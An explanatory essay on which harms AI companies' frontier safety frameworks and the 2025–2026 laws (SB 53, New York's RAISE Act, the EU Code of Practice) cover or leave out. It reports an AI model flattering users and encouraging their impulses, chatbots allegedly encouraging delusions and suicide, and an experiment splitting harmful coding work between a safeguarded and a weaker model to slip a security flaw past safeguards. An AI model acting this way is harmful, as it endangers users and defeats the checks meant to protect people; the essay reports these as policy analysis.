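The companies publicly gave their general reasons at the time. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. Google DeepMind leaves lesser risks to Google's AI Principles and its other safety practices.

OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion in April 2025 is closer to what critics of narrowing allege. It wrote that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", which implies that a company could not fix them alone. There is no evidence that its models' risk scores prompted the decision, though the timing looks convenient because recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

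The three frameworks give no specific reason for omitting job losses, but OpenAI's criteria would exclude them. If a model let firms replace ten million workers who each earn $50,000 a year, the workers would lose $500 billion in the first year. That meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm if lost wages count as economic damage. How this would happen is easy to describe, and no tool available in 2021 could have done the work. The risk is at least partly measurable, since OpenAI already tests its models on tasks from 44 occupations. But the criteria also require the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Layoffs may take years, and governments can retrain workers or pay them benefits. This requirement excludes most harms that build up slowly, however large they become.

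### Critics from social science and from MIRI

Some social scientists think that AI safety researchers favour technical problems because of the community they belong to. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace many of the field's ideas to longtermism and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. They argue that the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. Because members also take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, a moral conviction about which dangers matter most can reach policymakers as expert knowledge.

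In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe concentrate on the engineering. They respond to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, then at Google, and his colleagues about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a designer did not intend. One example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to. Raji and Dobbe compared this approach with real incidents and found that it explained only part of what had gone wrong, so they also needed to look at the people and organisations around each system. If safety means doing what the designer intended, a hiring program that rejects qualified people as its buyer wished does not count as a failure.

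In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by MIRI, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a nearly opposite complaint, though they do not speak for the whole institute. They believe that if anyone builds superintelligence, the most likely outcome is disaster, and that the frameworks make this danger look manageable. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where a company should avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for those it still can't detect. They found that companies put most of their effort into known dangers and had almost no plan for undetected ones.

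Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic's March 2025 policy left out highly persuasive models because the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Yet the same policy required staff to make a compelling case that the dangers they hadn't evaluated were not substantial. Collman and colleagues point out that not understanding a danger is no reason to think it small. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. They suspect that companies don't publish such an estimate because an honest one would scare off investors and alarm policymakers, but they have no direct evidence of this motive.

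Collman and colleagues reviewed versions of the frameworks dating from 2023 to early 2025. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Risk Reports have had to assess overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, which is part of what the reviewers asked for. Collman and colleagues accept that an estimate for unforeseen dangers would still be largely guesswork, but say that other people can at least criticise a published guess.

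They complain that experts leave out what they cannot measure, which is a clear case of narrowing. Raji and Dobbe also describe narrowing, because engineers can correct a robot's instructions more easily than a buyer's motives. Ahmed and colleagues describe people who devote their careers to superintelligence, a problem that nobody can yet measure well or solve. Their values explain this choice better than their tools do, so it is not a case of narrowing.

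The critics would also revise the frameworks differently. A company that stopped work on superintelligence would address much of MIRI's complaint without making its existing products less biased. But both complaints can be right, because a framework can omit social harms as well as unforeseen technical ones.

### Harms that no single model causes

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model". In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) objects that a disaster may have many causes or involve many models. For instance, AI might speed up an arms race, or propaganda might gradually destroy trust in elections. Testing a model in a laboratory can't reveal these dangers, which depend on how governments and voters react.

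People can also do harm by combining models that are safe separately. Kasirzadeh cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who split harmful tasks between two models. A powerful model with good safeguards did the difficult parts, which looked innocent, and a weaker model with poor safeguards did the rest. One such pair wrote code with a deliberate security flaw in 43 per cent of attempts, while neither model alone succeeded in more than 3 per cent.

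Smaller harms can add up as well. If *n* systems each cause harm *h*, the total is

H = n × h

If the threshold for a catastrophe is 1,000 deaths and 50 systems from different companies each contribute to 40 deaths, every system passes its own test even though 2,000 people die.

The threshold itself is a matter of judgement. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) sets it at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion and acknowledges that these figures are somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI defines severe harm differently. Kasirzadeh warns that a company could argue for a higher threshold to escape stricter rules.

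Her objection applies less to Anthropic's current policy, which no longer requires a model to be the direct cause and covers automated research partly because of its indirect effects. Kasirzadeh also admits that the tools she suggests, such as simulators of many models interacting, would be hard to build and trust. Still, a company can't easily test its model alongside every rival's, including secret ones. A public body with access to all of them would be better placed to run such tests.

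### The case for separate rules

The companies' best defence is that enormous harms need separate rules. A product team can use thousands of complaints about biased answers to improve the next version, but developers shouldn't wait for an engineered pandemic to learn how to prevent one. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Google DeepMind likewise reserves its most rigorous governance for the most critical threats. If one document covered every harm, the people writing it might spend most of their time on the common ones.

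This justifies separate rules for catastrophes, but not weaker rules, or none, for everything else. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* says a framework could cover other risks that people consider unacceptable.

The companies have a stronger answer to the charge that they list only problems they can fix. OpenAI's framework sets a "critical" threshold for each of its three main dangers. In 2025 the company had not specified safeguards for any of these thresholds, and it promised to halt further development of a model that reached one until it had specified them.

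That promise was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the hacking threshold. After this and a security incident, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It put its largest planned run of that kind on hold while smaller ones continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards for the model's release. OpenAI decided for itself which work could resume and when, but it had listed a danger without knowing the remedy and later accepted delays because of that danger.

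The listed risks therefore match the available controls poorly, which is strong evidence against the critics. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, also covers manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI calls most of its methods for these risks exploratory. This is weaker evidence because the company wrote the document to satisfy new laws.

### Where the missing subjects went

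In May 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index that tracks the tasks people give to Claude. OpenAI's tests of occupational tasks could also help economists anticipate effects on jobs, and Google pays for training courses. But none of the three companies has published a rule that would delay a release because of expected job losses. OpenAI advertises high scores on its occupational tests when it launches a model.

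**Concentration of power.** Anthropic's framework partly covers this subject. Its threshold for automated research mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", and the company recommends that developers of models that reach this threshold have controls strong enough to stop even their own chief executives from evading the rules. In its constitution for Claude, the document that describes how it wants the model to behave, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. These are serious measures against a coup or a rogue executive, but they do not limit how much of the economy an AI company could control by selling a good product. OpenAI's Charter does not define undue concentration of power or specify who would check for it.

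Of the risks the frameworks leave out, harm to users' mental health has come closest to being grounds for blocking a launch. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. Some expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and announced that problems with a model's behaviour could in future block a launch, even without a clear numerical measure of them.

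That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI can now block a launch over such harms, but it has not said how bad test results would have to be for it to do so. Anthropic and Google also have rules and tests on self-harm, but neither has published such a limit. Families and state governments have begun suing AI companies over these harms.

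**Bias.** All three companies test for bias. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it had produced images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and the feature stayed off for about six months. Google didn't need a frontier safety framework to do this. But it acted after public ridicule, and people denied loans by a biased system rarely attract as much attention.

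**Environmental impact.** In 2025 Google estimated that a typical text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. A billion such requests a day would need an average of about 10 megawatts, which is modest for a data centre, but the estimate leaves out training. Even with a low figure per request, total use could become large if the number of requests keeps growing. The power to limit it lies mostly outside the companies, since local governments can refuse permission for a data centre and utilities can refuse to connect it.

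**Whether to build the systems at all.** In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it. This could change who builds the technology, but somebody would still build it. Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful developers should be among the leaders. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should build superintelligence until it is proven safe, or ever. The institute campaigns for a prohibition and chose the questions, so the exact figure deserves some caution. None of the companies has a process through which such a majority could stop development.

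The companies have thus addressed elsewhere most of the subjects that their frameworks exclude, and sooner than anyone addressed the ownership of modified organisms after 1975. But they have mostly studied these harms or written rules for how a model should respond to users, and have rarely said in advance what would make them stop a release.

### Who can approve a release or waive the rules

| Company | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision or must approve it | Who changes the framework |
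|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' models being just as risky | The same two executives propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the decision | The advisory group recommends changes, and the company's leadership decides |
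| Google DeepMind | "The appropriate governance function" | Legal, compliance and safety reviews, with ways to escalate a problem | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version |

Google DeepMind's section on governance does not name any person or committee, so outsiders can't tell whom to hold responsible.

OpenAI describes its process in more detail. The company's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without them. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The board committee has more power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee can halt a release and that its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had delayed some releases. This is good evidence that the check works, because the testimony was sworn and critics of the company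 reported it.

The committee also depends on the staff who run the tests. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The members of Anthropic's Trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers have needed its approval. But it ordinarily learns of a release decision only after the executives have made it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps make those decisions, also decides what the policy means when its wording is unclear.

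The companies can loosen the rules as well as interpret them. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished some tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed tests were worse. Collman and colleagues noticed that it had also deleted a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. When Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, a board member wrote that the company wanted flexible responses instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of its framework that it might drop the commitment if competitors made no similar ones.

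OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind can accept weaker security than it recommends if other companies protect similar models no better, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

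Some of these decisions are not technical. Google DeepMind recommends against the strongest security for models that can help hackers, partly because of the "costs to innovation". Its engineers know far more than the public about how thieves might steal a model, but they have no special knowledge of how much extra risk of theft other people should bear so that the company can develop products faster.

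### Experiments in asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted and scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

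C = p₁ × p₂

A statement with 90 per cent support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with unanimous support in one group and 50 per cent in the other scores 0.5. The method keeps a majority from imposing its views on a minority, but it also removes the subjects people disagree on most, as the 90 per cent rule did at Asilomar in 2017.

About half of the resulting rules overlapped with the ones Anthropic already used. The researchers trained one small model on the public's rules and another on the company's. The two were equally good at language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories tested. The exercise had a modest effect on Claude 3, because Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution it used for that model.

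OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries had applied. The company said at the start that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and compared their answers with its own rules, the Model Spec. The answers mostly agreed with the rules. Where they did not, OpenAI adopted some changes and rejected or postponed others.

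Both companies let the public influence how a chatbot talks. Neither asked participants which dangers belonged in its safety framework, how much risk was acceptable or what should stop a release. Members of the public may know too little to judge a test of hacking ability, but the residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, knew little biology when they began 75 hours of hearings in 1976. The British nanotechnology workshops of 2008 changed a funding call because the research council asked about a decision it was about to make. Before an AI company next revises its framework, it could ask a public panel how much emotional dependence among users should delay a model's release.

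## 2025 to 2026: laws and lawsuits take up the AI companies' definitions

Within a day of the 1975 conference, the NIH had adopted the biologists' rules for the research it paid for. Legal requirements for the AI companies' safety frameworks took longer. In September 2025, two years after Anthropic published the first framework, California became the first American state to require them, with a law known as SB 53. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a finding that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice" but that some disclosed too little.

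SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties. A company that develops the largest models and has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework, explain how it sets its capability thresholds, and follow the framework. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's yearly revenue.

Under SB 53, the company still chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards. The NIH guidelines of 1976 specified which laboratory and which host bacterium an experiment needed, and SB 53 contains nothing comparable. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers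 and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does go further than the NIH guidelines in one respect, because it binds private companies and they did not.

### Which harms count

SB 53 deals only with "catastrophic risk". A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute to it in one of these ways:

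- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

If a chatbot encouraged 60 people, in separate conversations, to kill themselves, and they did, the law would not cover their deaths. The deaths would exceed 50, but they would not be one incident, and encouraging suicide is not on the list. The law excludes job losses for similar reasons. It may even exclude a hacker's use of a model to attack a hospital, since the hacker is overseeing the attack.

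This list resembles the companies' own, but the legislature didn't simply copy them. California's minimums are far lower than those in OpenAI's framework, and the law covers hacking, for which Anthropic's framework has no threshold. A similar list had already appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which singled out models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks or escape human control. The order came a month after Anthropic's first policy and before OpenAI's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the laws and the companies' practices developed together, because many of the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on several of them.

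New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now has almost the same definition as SB 53. The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is broader. Companies can choose to follow it to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

| | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, with some exceptions |
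| Harms named | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and some other crimes without human oversight, loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | No fixed number |
| Left to the company | Capability thresholds and safeguards | Risk levels, safeguards and what counts as acceptable |
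| Duty to look for other harms | None | Yes |

The last row shows the most important difference. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must always assess the four named risks and must also list others, considering risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include mental health, discrimination, the environment, economic security and concentration of power, and they cover most of what the companies' frameworks leave out.

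The company then filters the list. A risk counts as "systemic" only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread widely through the products built on a model. If a model favours men when it sorts job applications, the company has to consider discrimination, but older and smaller models are biased too, so it can argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models and drop it. Emotional dependence might stay on the list if more capable models proved better at keeping people attached. The company would then have to decide how much was acceptable and hold back any model that exceeded the limit. The California law contains no such requirement, even for biological weapons.

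The Code has already led OpenAI to widen its list of risks. The company had dropped persuasion from its framework, but it now covers manipulation in its document on legal compliance.

### What lawmakers dropped

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom objected that it regulated models by size and ignored whether people were using them for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He then asked a group led by two academics and the president of a think tank to recommend an alternative.

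Their report shaped SB 53, but the companies did not write the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors, including the youth organisation Encode Justice. Trade unions and Anthropic supported it, and several industry associations opposed it or wanted changes. To meet the associations' objections, legislators dropped compulsory independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered.

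Industry pressure therefore weakened the duties much more than it shortened the list of harms, which had been short from the start. According to the committee's analysis, one reason the list was short is that the governor's group had advised legislators to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. Each listed danger involves something that once took an expert.

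This reason is respectable, and the committee gave it at the time, but it doesn't explain every omission. The same analysis acknowledges that bias, privacy violations and job losses had already happened, while scientists were still debating loss of control. It also cites studies in which chatbots were more persuasive than people. That is surely a new ability, yet the law doesn't include persuasion.

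New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025). It would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the technology industry pressed for changes. Governor Kathy Hochul said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it.

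The amendments removed the ban and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. They added loss of control to the list and lowered the minimum number of victims from 100 to just over 50. The law now covers slightly more dangers than the original but requires developers to do much less about them. New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a new state office, funded by the large developers, with the power to write detailed rules. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

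The argument over which harms to include was fiercest in Europe. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the Code, with hundreds of participants from industry, universities and civil society. In the third draft, published in March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, as Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* points out. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter published by the digital rights group CDT, protested that the drafters had also made it voluntary to assess risks from child sexual abuse material. CDT's own analysis, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), blames the decision to count only risks that come from the most advanced abilities, and notes that the AI Act itself mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

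The final Code met some of the critics' demands. It requires companies to consider these risks when they draw up their lists, but it keeps the filter that CDT objected to. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He said the companies had obtained important concessions too.

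These negotiations only partly repeat the history of recombinant DNA. The NIH adopted a list that biologists had drawn up for themselves. In California, campaigners who worried about catastrophes wanted a narrow law, and much of the industry would have preferred no law.

### The June 2026 order and the licensing dispute

The federal government became interested in the same dangers when it saw what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to the model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws without human help. According to CSIS, the White House then considered requiring companies to submit their most capable models for review. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only after they had been "proven safe".

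The executive order issued in early June was milder. It set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic withdrew both, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need permission in practice.

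On paper this is wrong, because no law requires a company to take part in the reviews, and export controls are a separate and much older power. But a company that had watched Anthropic lose access to its own market for nearly three weeks might not feel free to refuse. The arrangement also lacks the usual protections for a licence applicant, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework worked.

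This secrecy makes it hard to check which harms the officials look for. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests the models, has agreements with five leading developers to assess their models' abilities and the consequences for national security. There is no sign that it can delay a model because of its effects on children or jobs.

### The lawsuits of October and November 2026

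States have sued over some of the omitted harms. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) summarises the complaints, which allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

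No court has established these allegations as fact. Most of what is on record comes from OpenAI itself, including its withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update and its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. Neither proves that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, since many people may have turned to it because they were already in distress.

The attorneys general argue that OpenAI misled its customers, so they don't need to show that 50 people died in one incident. The harm can be small, gradual and spread over many households, which is an advantage over the safety laws. But a suit over misleading claims comes after the harm, and it depends partly on what the company said, so a company that promised less might be harder to sue even if its product were no safer.

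On 12 November Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other non-profits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

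A warning about what a technology might do is weak evidence that selling it today is unlawful, and judges may think a legislature should make a decision this large. But the suit puts the question of whether to build the technology at all before a public authority, a question the Asilomar organisers set aside in 1975. SB 53 doesn't prevent such a suit, because its duties are additional to those under other laws. A company can't defend itself simply by showing that it followed its framework.

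### Do the other laws fill the gap?

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in the same year as SB 53. This counts against the view that legislators who have passed a law on "AI safety" will think the job is done. Catastrophic risk is an unusual subject for AI laws in other states too. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state laws and bills on AI deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers.

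The other reading, that these laws properly handle the rest, fits some harms better than others. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. Operators must also remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break. The law would do little for the man who talks to Claude every evening and has stopped seeing his friends, because he is an adult and may never mention suicide.

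Laws cover bias in hiring better. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. But such laws mostly apply to employers, who usually can't retrain the model.

The laws are weakest on job losses. New York asks employers who announce mass layoffs whether automation is a cause, which may eventually produce useful figures but doesn't slow the layoffs. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped California employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Even that bill would not have limited the number of dismissals.

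The companies' definitions could still become the upper limit on what governments regulate. SB 53 already overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so no California city can now set its own, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did for recombinant DNA in 1977. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to change which models and companies SB 53 covers, but it doesn't have to reconsider which harms count.

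The larger threat is federal law. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the common elements of the state safety laws and then override the states. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls the narrow definition of safety the proposal's most consequential framing choice. The definition leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. She thinks the choice is defensible, because the worst disasters fall within the definition, but also convenient for a company whose everyday costs come from rules on the problems it leaves out. She doesn't accuse OpenAI of picking easy problems, since there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself.

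Under OpenAI's proposal, federal law would replace state rules only on "the same frontier safety risks". If Congress defined that phrase tightly, states could keep their laws on chatbots and hiring. Khan expects years of litigation over what the phrase covers if Congress doesn't define it tightly. She also warns that Congress might override state laws before the federal tests meant to replace them exist.

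President Trump asked for more than OpenAI did when his executive order of December 2025 called for a single national standard that would override conflicting state laws on AI. The order exempted child safety but singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as an example of what was wrong with state regulation.
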